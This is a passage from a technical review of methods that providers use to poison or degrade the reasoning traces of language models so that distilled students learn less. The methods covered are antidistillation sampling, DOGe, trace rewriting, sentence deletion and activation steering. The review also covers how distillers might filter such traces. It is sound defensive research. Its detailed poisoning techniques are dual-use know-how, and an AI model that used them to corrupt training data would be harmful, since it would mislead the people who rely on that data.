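2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the proxy's loss on those solutions.
3. Store the two copies of the proxy, $\theta+\epsilon g$ and $\theta-\epsilon g$.

Then, for every token of every answer:

1. Run the teacher on the text so far to get its log-probabilities.
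2. Run both copies of the proxy on the same text.
3. Subtract one copy's log-probabilities from the other's and divide by $2\epsilon$.
4. Multiply the result by $\lambda$, add it to the teacher's scaled log-probabilities, and draw the next token.

Each token therefore requires two extra forward passes through the proxy, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Savani and colleagues used a proxy about half the size of the teacher, which roughly doubled the computation. Going by parameter counts, a proxy of 1.5 billion parameters would add about 43% to the computation for their 7-billion-parameter teacher. The proxy must also share the teacher's vocabulary, since the provider adds the two models' scores token by token. The student can have any vocabulary because it receives only text.

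### One token, worked through

In the school problem, Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months. The teacher has written "Jack drives 111,000 miles a year." and must choose the next token. Suppose the only candidates are "Then", "Wait" and "fiber", and that $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$. The probabilities for the teacher and the two copies in this table are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

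| | "Then" | "Wait" | "fiber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Worse copy of the proxy | 73.24% | 20.40% | 6.36% |
| Better copy of the proxy | 74.76% | 19.60% | 5.64% |
| Penalty $\widehat{\Delta}$ | −1.03 | 2.00 | 6.01 |
| Sampling probability at $\lambda = 0.2$ | 67.3% | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Sampling probability at $\lambda = 1$ | 5.0% | 24.4% | 70.6% |

For "Wait", the penalty is $\log(0.2040/0.1960)/0.02 = 2.00$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the provider multiplies the teacher's 19% by $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49, which gives 0.283. The same calculation gives 0.651 for "Then" and 0.033 for "fiber". Dividing these three numbers by their sum, 0.968, gives the probabilities in the table.

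At the lower strength, the teacher still usually writes "Then". The main change is that it writes "Wait" more often, which a reader would hardly notice at the start of a sentence. But "fiber" becomes more than three times as likely. If every position in a 300-token answer looked like this one, the answer would contain about ten stray words instead of three. At the higher strength, "fiber" is the most likely choice. The penalty is inside an exponential, so a large enough $\lambda$ outweighs any difference in the teacher's original probabilities.

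Unless the penalties are all zero, some are positive and others negative, because token probabilities must sum to one. If the worse copy gives more weight to some tokens, it must give less to others. The penalties average to zero when weighted by the proxy's own probabilities. The method can therefore nearly always favour some token, but the teacher may give that token a very low probability.

### How much students lost

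The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different developer and has a different vocabulary. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH (the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from) and MMLU. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of each training set for computing $g$ and used the rest to train students. They searched for the training settings that helped students most, so that poor settings would not put the students at a disadvantage.

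A teacher that makes more mistakes teaches worse, so a drop in the student's accuracy wouldn't by itself show that the choice of tokens mattered. Savani and colleagues compared their method with raising the temperature, which also adds unlikely tokens but doesn't select the ones that harm the student. They varied $\lambda$ for their method and the temperature for the other, then compared students whose teachers were equally accurate.

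In the table, the MMLU figures and those for the teacher that starts at 90% come from the September 2025 version of the paper. The GSM8K figures come from an April 2025 talk by Zico Kolter, who wrote the paper with Savani and colleagues.

| Setting | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on ordinary traces | Student trained on poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72%, of which the defence costs 4% | up to 52% | as low as 40% |
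| Small loss of accuracy | falls from 90% to 89% | 65% | 56% |
| GSM8K, April 2025 | about 80% under the defence | 62% | about 45% |

When the method lowered the teacher's score from 90% to 89%, it also weakened the student. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same loss in the teacher did not hurt the student at all. This is the method's most useful result for a provider, since few customers would notice a one-point drop. However, the student still reached 56%, so the distiller got a weaker but still useful model.

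The effect varied a lot between tasks. In Savani and colleagues' conference slides, when the teacher lost five points, students lost about 10, 20 and 3 points on the three benchmarks. The slides' note "Hard task, academic scale" presumably refers to the 3-point loss and to MATH. A student of this size may gain little from distillation on hard competition problems, so a defence would have little gain to remove.

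To make distillation pointless, the provider has to reduce the student's accuracy to what it was before training. In early GSM8K results, the method did this with the teacher at 70% accuracy, while raising the temperature did it only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Libon and colleagues described a similar trade-off, in which the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy and the student lost about 40%, ending below its starting point. Kolter said in his talk that no provider would want to lose that much accuracy, and called the method "not a practical approach yet".

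Leaving the worked steps out of the teacher's answers can have a similar effect without changing the teacher's own accuracy. Jiang's student lost 36 points on MATH-500 this way, though this loss can't be compared directly with the one from antidistillation sampling because the models and data differ. Antidistillation sampling is therefore worth using only for a provider whose customers need to see the reasoning.

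### Is the penalty better than random noise?

Savani and colleagues tested whether the gradient calculation matters or whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. They shuffled the computed penalties among the tokens and flipped signs at random, which keeps the sizes of the penalties but breaks the link between each penalty and its token. The real penalties gave a better trade-off between teacher accuracy and student accuracy than the shuffled ones, so the method identifies tokens that are worse for students than random ones.

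They also tracked the losses during distillation. The student's loss fell on the poisoned traces and rose on the held-out solutions, so the student learned the poisoned text, and learning it moved the student away from good solutions. The drop in test accuracy shows that the student also solved fewer problems. The rising loss alone could have meant only that the student had picked up a strange style and no longer predicted ordinary prose well.

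The published samples suggest how the damage occurs. When the teacher's accuracy is 82%, an otherwise normal solution to a problem about a girl saving for a wallet ends with the stray words "beverage" and "Stingy Betty". At 71%, the trace for a question about paintings repeats "fiber", includes a claim that the model only handles XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other), and then reaches a correct solution. Dao and colleagues call this pattern "anti-distillation hacking".

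These samples also show how sensitive the method is to $\lambda$. The teacher scored 82% at $\lambda = 0.0025$, 71% at 0.0036 and 28% at 0.0065, so increasing $\lambda$ by a factor of 2.6 cut the teacher's score by 54 percentage points. A provider also can't copy a good value from another setup, because the size of the penalty depends on the proxy and its gradient. When *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reran the method as a baseline, the method worked best at $\lambda = 0.0868$, about 35 times the lowest value above.

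### DOGe retrains the last layer

For Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), Li and colleagues retrain only the teacher's last layer, $W$, which turns the model's internal vector into logits. The teacher then generates altered text with no proxy running beside it. The provider can store the altered layer separately and swap it in or out.

The training objective has two parts. For each token $y$ in an answer, it is

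$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_W(y \mid x_{\le t}) \;-\; \lambda\, m \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W \,\|\, p_{P_i}\big),$$

where $p_W$ is the teacher's distribution with the new layer and $p_{P_i}$ is the distribution of the $i$-th of $N$ proxy students. The first part keeps the teacher close to correct answers, which it wrote itself before the retraining. The second rewards it for differing from the proxies. Li and colleagues print the second part with a plus sign, but their description makes it clear that training should increase the divergence. They also flatten the distributions with a temperature of 2 before comparing them.

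The mask $m$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so training pushes only the reasoning away from the proxies. This protects the final answer only indirectly, because the same $W$ produces both kinds of token. If training raises an odd word's score in the reasoning, it can also raise that word's score in the answer, and only the first part of the objective counteracts this.

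This objective measures how much the teacher's text differs from what a proxy would write, not how much it harms a student, as antidistillation sampling does. Suppose the correct next number is 111, and the teacher gives it a probability of 90% while the proxy gives it 1%. That token alone adds $0.9\log(0.9/0.01)$, or about 4.05, to the divergence. This counts as a success for the defence under the objective, even though a student would learn something from exactly this kind of token.

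Li and colleagues' theorem that the training degrades students assumes that students learn effectively from text resembling the proxies' own output. That can't be true of a student identical to the proxy, because when a model trains on samples from its own distribution, the expected first step is zero. The penalties in antidistillation sampling average to zero for the same reason. The support for DOGe therefore comes from the experiments.

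### What DOGe did to teachers and students

The retraining took 100 steps with 128 examples each. Li and colleagues defended two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as its proxy, and Qwen3-8B with a 4-billion-parameter one. They then trained two small students from other families on the altered outputs. They tested on GSM8K, MATH and two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the DeepSeek teacher after retraining on GSM8K.

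| Test | Defended teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the Llama student lost between 8.4 and 17.8 points and the Gemma student between 15.2 and 23.1. This trade-off appears far better than that of antidistillation sampling, since the students lost many points and the teachers almost none. Li and colleagues attribute the teachers' small gains in mathematics to more robust reasoning. The gains could also come from the extra training on arithmetic or from chance, as all the experiments used a single random seed.

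The students' losses are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues define the baseline in two ways. In their description of the metrics, the "original" student is one trained on the undefended teacher's outputs, but in the caption to their main results, it is the student before any distillation. If the first definition applies, the table shows how much the defence lowered the student's performance. If the second applies, the experiment lacks the comparison needed to separate the defence's effect from that of distillation itself, because a model of one billion parameters might get worse after training on a larger model's long reasoning even without a defence.

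The largest loss also suggests that the damage was easy to notice. Li and colleagues describe the Gemma student's result on CommonsenseQA as about five times worse than the original. A 39-point drop to one fifth of the original score is a fall from about 49% to about 10%. Guessing would give 20%, since each question has five options. A student that scores half of that has probably stopped producing recognisable answers. The distiller would see the low score at the first test and know that something was wrong with the data.

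The strength $\lambda$ was again difficult to set. At 0.00001, the teacher was almost unaffected but the protection was modest. The default of 0.00003 gave the results above. At 0.0001, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero. One likely reason is that the divergence has no upper limit, so a teacher can keep increasing it by writing tokens to which the proxies assign almost no probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good value takes an extensive search. Each attempt requires retraining the layer, whereas a provider using antidistillation sampling can change $\lambda$ between requests.

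They also tried Tulu, a general collection of instructions, in place of GSM8K for the retraining. They report in the main text that this hurt students more, but in the appendix that it hurt them slightly less, with losses of 6.4 to 21.3 points. General data works in both accounts, but it is unclear whether it works better than GSM8K.

Li and colleagues suggest that DOGe could even protect models whose weights are public, since the defence is part of the weights. That seems optimistic, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the same layer, and installing the defence took only 100 steps.

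### When the real student differs from the proxy

Both methods harmed students from a different model family than the proxy. Antidistillation sampling used a Qwen proxy and harmed a Llama student, and Savani and colleagues found broadly similar results on GSM8K when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the same family. DOGe used Qwen proxies and harmed Llama and Gemma students. By comparison, the logit matrix of Fang and colleagues was about half as effective on students other than the proxies.

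This transfer may partly occur because stray words and broken sentences are bad training data for any student, so a defence that produces them doesn't need an accurate proxy. That can't fully explain antidistillation sampling, because shuffled penalties, which are random disturbances of the same size, worked less well. Li and colleagues ran no such control. They found that using two proxies instead of one changed the results by less than one point, and concluded that a single proxy is enough. But both proxies were Qwen3 models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the second added little variety.

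The small size of the students tested is a larger gap in the evidence. The main students had 3 billion parameters in one paper and 1 billion in the other. Savani and colleagues include one run with a student twice the size of the proxy (a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen proxy). A company that distills a leading model would probably train a student many times larger than these. A large student already solves most of the problems that a small proxy fails, so the tokens that harm the proxy may not harm the student. The provider could use a larger proxy, but antidistillation sampling takes more compute as the proxy gets larger.

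The choice of which task to protect also matters. Savani and colleagues computed the gradient $g$ from held-out problems in the same benchmark they later used to test the student. A real provider doesn't know whether a distiller wants arithmetic, programming or legal reasoning, and would have to choose a loss that covers all of them. If the gradients for different tasks point in different directions, averaging them would weaken the effect on each task. DOGe seems less dependent on this choice, because retraining the teacher on arithmetic also harmed students' performance on science and everyday knowledge. This fits the idea that the students learned a generally broken way of writing.

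A real student also moves away from the proxy as it trains. The penalty describes one small step of plain gradient descent from the proxy's starting parameters, while a student takes many steps, usually with a more elaborate optimiser. But $g$ stays fixed, as the target direction does in gradient redirection, and the rising loss on held-out solutions indicates that the small effects accumulated in the experiments.

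The distiller's own choices can widen the gap further. Hartman and Choraria (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a distiller can statistically distinguish altered traces from normal ones, then discard them or query the model again. In his April 2025 talk, Kolter said he was sure filters could circumvent antidistillation sampling.

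## Can reasoning be rewritten before it is shown?

Antidistillation sampling and DOGe both use a proxy student to find words that harm a student trained on them. Three methods from 2026 work on larger units of text. One uses a second model to rewrite the finished trace, another deletes the sentences in which the teacher plans and checks its work, and the third pushes the teacher into a style that makes poor training data. None of them needs gradients from a proxy student, and all three are designed to keep the final answer correct. Reported losses in student accuracy range from a few percentage points to 61, but the experiments differ so much that this range is weak evidence of which method is best.

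Suppose a model is asked how many pens Mira has left after she buys 7 boxes of 12 and gives away 15. The table shows how each method might alter a short reasoning trace for this problem. The traces are made-up examples, not outputs of real systems.

| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | Mira has 7 boxes of 12 pens. I'll find the total first and then subtract. 7 × 12 = 84. Did she give away 15 boxes or 15 pens? It was pens. 84 − 15 = 69. Check: 69 + 15 = 84. The answer is 69. |
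| Rewritten by a second model | The initial inventory is the product of the container cardinality, 7, and the per-container multiplicity, 12, whence 84. Diminution by the alienated quantity, 15, yields the residual. The answer is 69. |
| Planning and checking sentences deleted | Mira has 7 boxes of 12 pens. 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69. |
| Pushed into a "dead-end" style | 7 + 12 = 19, and 19 − 15 = 4, so she has 4 pens. That can't be right, because one box already holds 12. Starting again: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69. |

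### A second model rewrites the trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues present the rewriting method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. The teacher answers normally, a second language model rewrites the trace according to an instruction, and the customer receives only the rewritten version. The method assumes that a capable language model can identify what makes an explanation useful for training and remove it. With a different instruction, the second model can plant a watermark.

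Their simplest instruction asks the rewriter to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation" and keep the correct answer. They also searched for a better instruction in five rounds, each with these steps:

1. An optimiser model reads the instructions tried so far, with their scores, and proposes three new ones. The search adds three variations on the best candidate.
2. The rewriter applies each candidate to 100 GSM8K traces.
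3. Three proxy students train on the rewritten traces and then take a test of 100 other problems.
4. The candidate's score is the average accuracy the proxies lose compared with training on the original traces.

This comes to about 30 candidates and 90 short training runs. The search still needs proxy students, but it uses only their test scores and has to be run only once. The winning instruction tells the rewriter to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist will struggle to follow. It doesn't mention distillation.

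The gradient-based variants start from the list of vectors $E$ that represent the trace's tokens inside a proxy student. They move these vectors in small steps that should raise the proxy's loss on held-out problems after training:

$$E^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(E^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{E^{(k)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps each coordinate within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. After ten steps, the method replaces each vector with the nearest real token and leaves the final answer unchanged. The gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so a faster variant raises the proxy's loss on the trace itself. Another variant, which swaps 30 chosen tokens per trace, had little effect.

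### What rewriting did to students

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Savani and colleagues also defended, and the rewriter was the much larger gpt-oss-120b. All the gradient-based variants harmed students less than the instructions did. The table gives student accuracy in per cent for the optimised instruction. The last column shows results for students trained on final answers alone, without reasoning traces.

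| Task | Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The rewritten traces were barely more useful to student models than no traces. Withholding the trace would therefore protect slightly better and cost less, and the best-performing rewriting instruction already makes the trace hard for customers to follow.

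Ma, Yeoh and colleagues leave open why the gradient-based variants did worse. One likely reason is that the instruction search measured the accuracy of proxies after training, while the gradients only estimate the effect of a single step. The gradient-based variants also have to stay close to the original tokens, whereas a rewriter can replace every sentence, merge steps or leave out the statement of what a number means and still produce grammatical text.

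The rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy, by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter correcting the teacher's mistakes. Their tests with other model sizes, on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B as the student, support that explanation:

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 120 billion | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
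| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8 → 89.3 | 57.7 → 23.6 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

The teacher became more accurate only when the rewriter was larger than it. The extra accuracy came from the larger model, which the provider could have used to answer the question directly. On MATH, a limit of 2,048 tokens may also have cut off some of the teacher's solutions, which the rewriter could have finished.

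A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to use as a rewriter, so the last two rows are closer to its situation. In those rows, the student lost 27.5 and 34.6 points, and the teacher lost less than one. That is still a better trade-off than antidistillation sampling had on GSM8K in the April 2025 results, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the training data and the instructions to the models differed.

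### A guarantee against the hardest student to harm

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Trace*, begin with theory. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The provider releases altered traces $\tilde D$, and the distiller trains the best student it can on them. Since the provider doesn't know the student's architecture, it prepares for the one that its changes would harm least:

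$$\tilde D^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}}\ \inf_{\mathcal{H} \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h^{*}_{\mathcal{H}}(\tilde D);\,x\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of architectures the distiller might use, and $h^{*}_{\mathcal{H}}(\tilde D)$ is the student of architecture $\mathcal{H}$ that fits the altered traces best. $\mathcal{L}$ is that student's loss on the real task. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains the alterations the provider will accept, which must stay within limits on how much they damage the teacher and how easily a distiller could detect them.

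For example, suppose one alteration would give two possible students losses of 5 and 1, and another would give them losses of 3 and 2. A provider that knows it faces the first student should pick the first alteration, but one that doesn't know which student it faces should pick the second, because it guarantees a loss of at least 2. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe correspond to the case with a single known architecture, the proxy's.

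The theoretical claim is that a distiller whose architecture is in $\mathcal{F}$ can't get below the guaranteed loss. This follows from the definition of a minimum, and a provider still doesn't know how large that loss is. Calculating it would mean training every possible student on every acceptable set of traces. A single strong student that bad traces hardly affect would make the guarantee worthless. The distiller in this game trains on the traces as delivered, so the guarantee doesn't cover one who cleans them first.

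### Deleting the sentences that direct the reasoning

The theory is more useful for deciding where a provider should make changes. Hartman and colleagues argue that a few well-placed changes could do as much damage as altering the probabilities at every token and be harder to detect, much as changing a single pixel can fool an image classifier. They draw on research that found that certain sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. Their method, TraceGuard, poisons important sentences after the teacher has generated the trace. It requires no training and needs access only to the text.

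A later version of the paper, renamed *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describes a method called TARS that deletes sentences:

1. Classify each sentence of the trace by what it does, such as planning or checking.
2. Protect the sentences that set up the problem or give the final answer.
3. Rank the rest, starting with those that deal with uncertainty, then planning, then self-checking, then everything else. Within each group, sentences with a higher score come first.
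4. Delete the first $k$ sentences in the ranking.

This assumes that students learn from a trace how to decide which steps to take, as well as how to carry out the calculations. In the pens example, the rewritten trace keeps the arithmetic but omits the decision to find the total first.

Hartman and colleagues also derive a limit on how detectable the deletions are. If each token depends only on the $m$ tokens before it, deleting a sentence leaves at most $m$ tokens that follow the wrong context. With $k$ deletions, detectability grows at most in proportion to $km$. The limit assumes random deletions, with an added term for deletions that depend on the customer's prompt. But TARS picks sentences by their content, so a distiller could look for a shortage of planning sentences instead of an odd transition.

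The experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, with 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama students and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student, on GSM8K, MATH and a harder version of MMLU. Another test paired a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher with a Qwen student on other mathematics problems. Students lost more accuracy as the number of deletions rose from 5 to 30. Hartman and colleagues report that a comparison with random deletions confirmed that the chosen sentences mattered.

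The teacher's accuracy stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K regardless of the number of deletions, because the method leaves the final answer alone. The traces got much worse. A language model that judged their coherence, fluency and completeness gave the original GSM8K traces 4.89, compared with 4.68 after up to 5 deletions and 1.06 after up to 30. Raising the limit from 25 to 30 shortened the average trace by only 3 more tokens, presumably because almost nothing was left to delete, and at that point the provider is effectively hiding the reasoning.

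Scores for the longer MATH traces fell less, from 4.62 to 4.34 with 5 deletions and to 2.56 with 30. But their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, rose by 24% with 5 deletions and by 175% with 30. Antidistillation sampling changed perplexity by at most 7%, so the deletions were easier to spot on this measure. TARS did better on measures of similarity to the original trace, but a distiller doesn't have the original for comparison.

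### Pushing the teacher into another style

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) changes the teacher's style while it generates text. The method builds on Lippmann and Yang's 2025 finding that much of what a student gains from reasoning traces comes from copying the teacher's style, so spoiling that style should remove much of the benefit. By Ngo and Chattopadhyay's account, Lippmann and Yang gave a synthetic set of answers the same systematic framing, and students trained on these answers improved more than students trained on complex reasoning from a stronger model.

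They use four styles:

- "Scratchpad" reasons aloud in informal prose.
- "Distractor" begins with an unrelated problem and then returns to the question.
- "Dead-end" reaches a wrong result, retracts it and starts again.
- "Jargon" uses dense technical vocabulary.

The provider could request a style in the prompt, but a customer could countermand it there. Ngo and Chattopadhyay add a steering vector to the teacher's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer. To find the vector for one style, they have the teacher answer 200 problems normally and again in that style. For each layer $l$, they average the activations over all tokens of each answer and take the difference between the styled and the normal average. The mean difference over the 200 problems, scaled to length one, is the steering vector $\hat v^{(l)}$. During generation, they replace the activation $x_t^{(l)}$ at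 token $t$ with

$$\tilde x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l)} + \alpha\,\lVert x_t^{(l)}\rVert_2\,\hat v^{(l)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the added vector is 5% as long as the activation. The method steers only two of the teacher's 48 layers, for the first 50 to 150 tokens of the response. Without that limit, a response in the distractor style can ramble and never reach an answer. A secret key and the details of the request determine the style, so asking the same question again may produce a different style.

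The teacher was Gemma-3-12B, and the four students had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, training on a mixture of the four styles lowered the accuracy of three students by about 9 to 11%. On MATH-500, two of these students lost 10 to 12% and the third, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 5.7%. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7% on the two tasks. These figures appear to be percentage points. The teacher's accuracy changed little, and the effect on students was much smaller on multiple-choice tests.

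These figures apply if the provider steers every answer the distiller receives and leaves honest users' answers alone, so the provider needs a way to tell distillers from honest users. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay steered only half of the training answers, students did about as well as when no answers were steered. The damage became pronounced only when 75% or more were steered. Steering would therefore hardly affect a distiller who goes unnoticed on half of its accounts.

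### Do students copy the style or the reasoning?

Distilled models pick up their teachers' habits. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared word use on competition mathematics and found that a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 used connectives and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. This doesn't show that imitating R1's wording makes the distilled model better at mathematics.

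The steering experiments provide more direct evidence. On GSM8K, the distractor style alone cut the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-3B student by up to 32%. The teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other, so wrong answers in the training data can't explain the loss. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a 14-billion-parameter model rewrite the steered traces in a plain, uniform tone, students could learn from them again. The steered traces therefore still contained the information, but their style had interfered with learning.

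But two of the four styles change more than presentation, and a third may. Distractors add an irrelevant problem, dead ends add a wrong solution, and jargon can obscure which quantity a number refers to. The clean-up model was also told to remove irrelevant sentences, so its success doesn't separate the effect of style from that of content. TARS removes planning and checking sentences, which are also part of the reasoning.

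The results for the mixture of styles are also hard to reconcile with Lippmann and Yang's result. If students benefit from uniform framing, mixing styles should harm them more than using one. But the Qwen2.5-3B student lost far more from the distractor style alone than from the mixture. The content the teacher wrote in each style seems to have mattered more than whether the style stayed the same.

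A test by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. They asked the teacher to solve problems directly in esoteric technical language, without a rewriter. Students trained on the results came within 3% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary traces. Technical vocabulary alone may do little harm, or the small teacher may have ignored the instruction, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

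Together, the results support the claim that correct reasoning can be much harder to learn from when it comes in an awkward form. This is a weaker claim than the one behind the method. To isolate style, an experiment would have to keep the steps and their order fixed and change only the wording.

### Computation, access and effect

| | Trace rewriting | Sentence deletion (TARS) | Style steering |
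|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 90 short training runs, or none with the simple instruction | No training | 281 seconds to compute the vectors |
| Work per answer | A second model writes the whole trace again | Classify and rank every sentence | Add a vector at two layers |
| What the provider needs | The finished text and a capable rewriter | The finished text | The teacher's activations and a way to identify distillers |
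| Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K | 88.8% → 91.6% with a larger rewriter | Unchanged at 88.9% | Little change |
| Student's loss on GSM8K | 24 to 61 points | Grows with the number of deletions | About 6 to 11 points |

Style steering adds the least computation. The steered teacher produced 26.8 tokens per second, against 26.7 without steering, in the faster of two software setups. In the slower one, generating 20 answers took 18% longer with steering, partly because the answers were longer. Rewriting with a model of the teacher's size would roughly double the computation if the new trace is as long as the old one. Rewriting also prevents the customer from seeing any of the trace until the teacher has finished it.

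The losses in the last row can't be used to rank the methods, because the two studies used different models and training settings. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues defended a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained students for four passes over the data. Ngo and Chattopadhyay defended a 12-billion-parameter model that doesn't produce separate reasoning traces by default, used mostly larger students, and trained them for three passes at a fifth of the learning rate. Training with fewer passes and a lower learning rate may preserve more of a student's original ability, regardless of the defence.

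All three papers compare their method with antidistillation sampling, but this doesn't make their results comparable either. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues found rewriting much stronger than antidistillation sampling, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay found steering about equal to it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay first discarded answers that looped or had no ending, and 19% of the answers from antidistillation sampling had no final answer. Hartman and colleagues ran antidistillation sampling on the same teacher and proxy as Savani and colleagues, yet the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.6% at the weakest setting Hartman and colleagues list, about half the figure in the April 2025 results.

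## Does perturbation hold up against a determined distiller?

Most of the student losses described so far come from experiments with a passive distiller, who sends each prompt once and trains on the answer. A determined distiller would check the answers, clean them up and continue training afterwards. Several papers from 2026 tested these countermeasures against antidistillation sampling and found that they remove most of its effect. Trace rewriting and sentence deletion held up better, but mainly in tests by their inventors, who left out some obvious countermeasures.

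### Nine simple defences against a passive distiller

Simple defences can fail even against a passive distiller. In *DistillGuard*, published in March 2026, Jiang compared nine settings of three kinds of defence, using the same prompts and training method for each:

- **Perturbing.** A second model paraphrases the answer. At a strength of 0.3 it makes cautious changes, and at 0.7 bolder ones. At 1.0 it may restructure the answer freely as long as it stays correct.
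- **Poisoning.** The provider replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, which the teacher writes on request.
- **Restricting.** The provider removes the worked steps, or cuts every answer off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate reasoning mode switched off. The student and the paraphraser started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student trained on answers to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 open-ended requests. It was then tested on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10).

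The last two columns of the table average Jiang's two measures over the three tests: the student's score as a fraction of its score without the defense, and the fraction of its score the teacher loses. A provider wants both to be low.

| Defence | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, code (%) | Student, conversation (1–10) | Effectiveness of distillation | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
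| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, 0.3 | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Paraphrase, 0.7 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Paraphrase, 1.0 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| Poison 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| Poison 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
| Poison 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Remove worked steps | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
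| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the student, which did best in mathematics under the heaviest paraphrasing. Most of the differences in the student's scores are small enough to be due to chance. On 500 problems, two equally good students could easily differ by three points, and the highest code score is only four problems above the baseline. But paraphrasing broke some of the teacher's programs, and at full strength it lowered the teacher's score on the code test from 98.8% to about 87%.

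Poisoning hurt honest users more than the student. When 30% of answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student lost 1.2 points. Only the student's conversation score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

The table may understate how effective these defences can be. The student was already a capable model, and the table omits its score before distillation. If it learned little from the undefended answers, there was little learning for any defence to prevent. The teacher and student also come from the same model family, which may make distillation easier.

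The one large effect came from removing the worked steps, and it is hard to interpret for another reason. Jiang reports that the removal cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the steps from a finished solution should leave its final answer, and so its score, unchanged. The removal may often have deleted the answer too, or the grader may have failed to find it. If the student's training data had the same fault, the student's drop to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the steps.

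Jiang concludes from his experiments, without claiming a proof, that an answer keeps its value for training if rewording preserves its correctness and meaning. The trace-rewriting results are a likely counterexample, since students trained on the rewritten traces lost up to 61 points even though the final answers stayed correct. That rewriter's instruction was chosen because it harmed students, whereas Jiang's paraphraser only had to vary the wording. He did not test antidistillation sampling or any other defence designed around a proxy student.

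### Choosing which answers to train on

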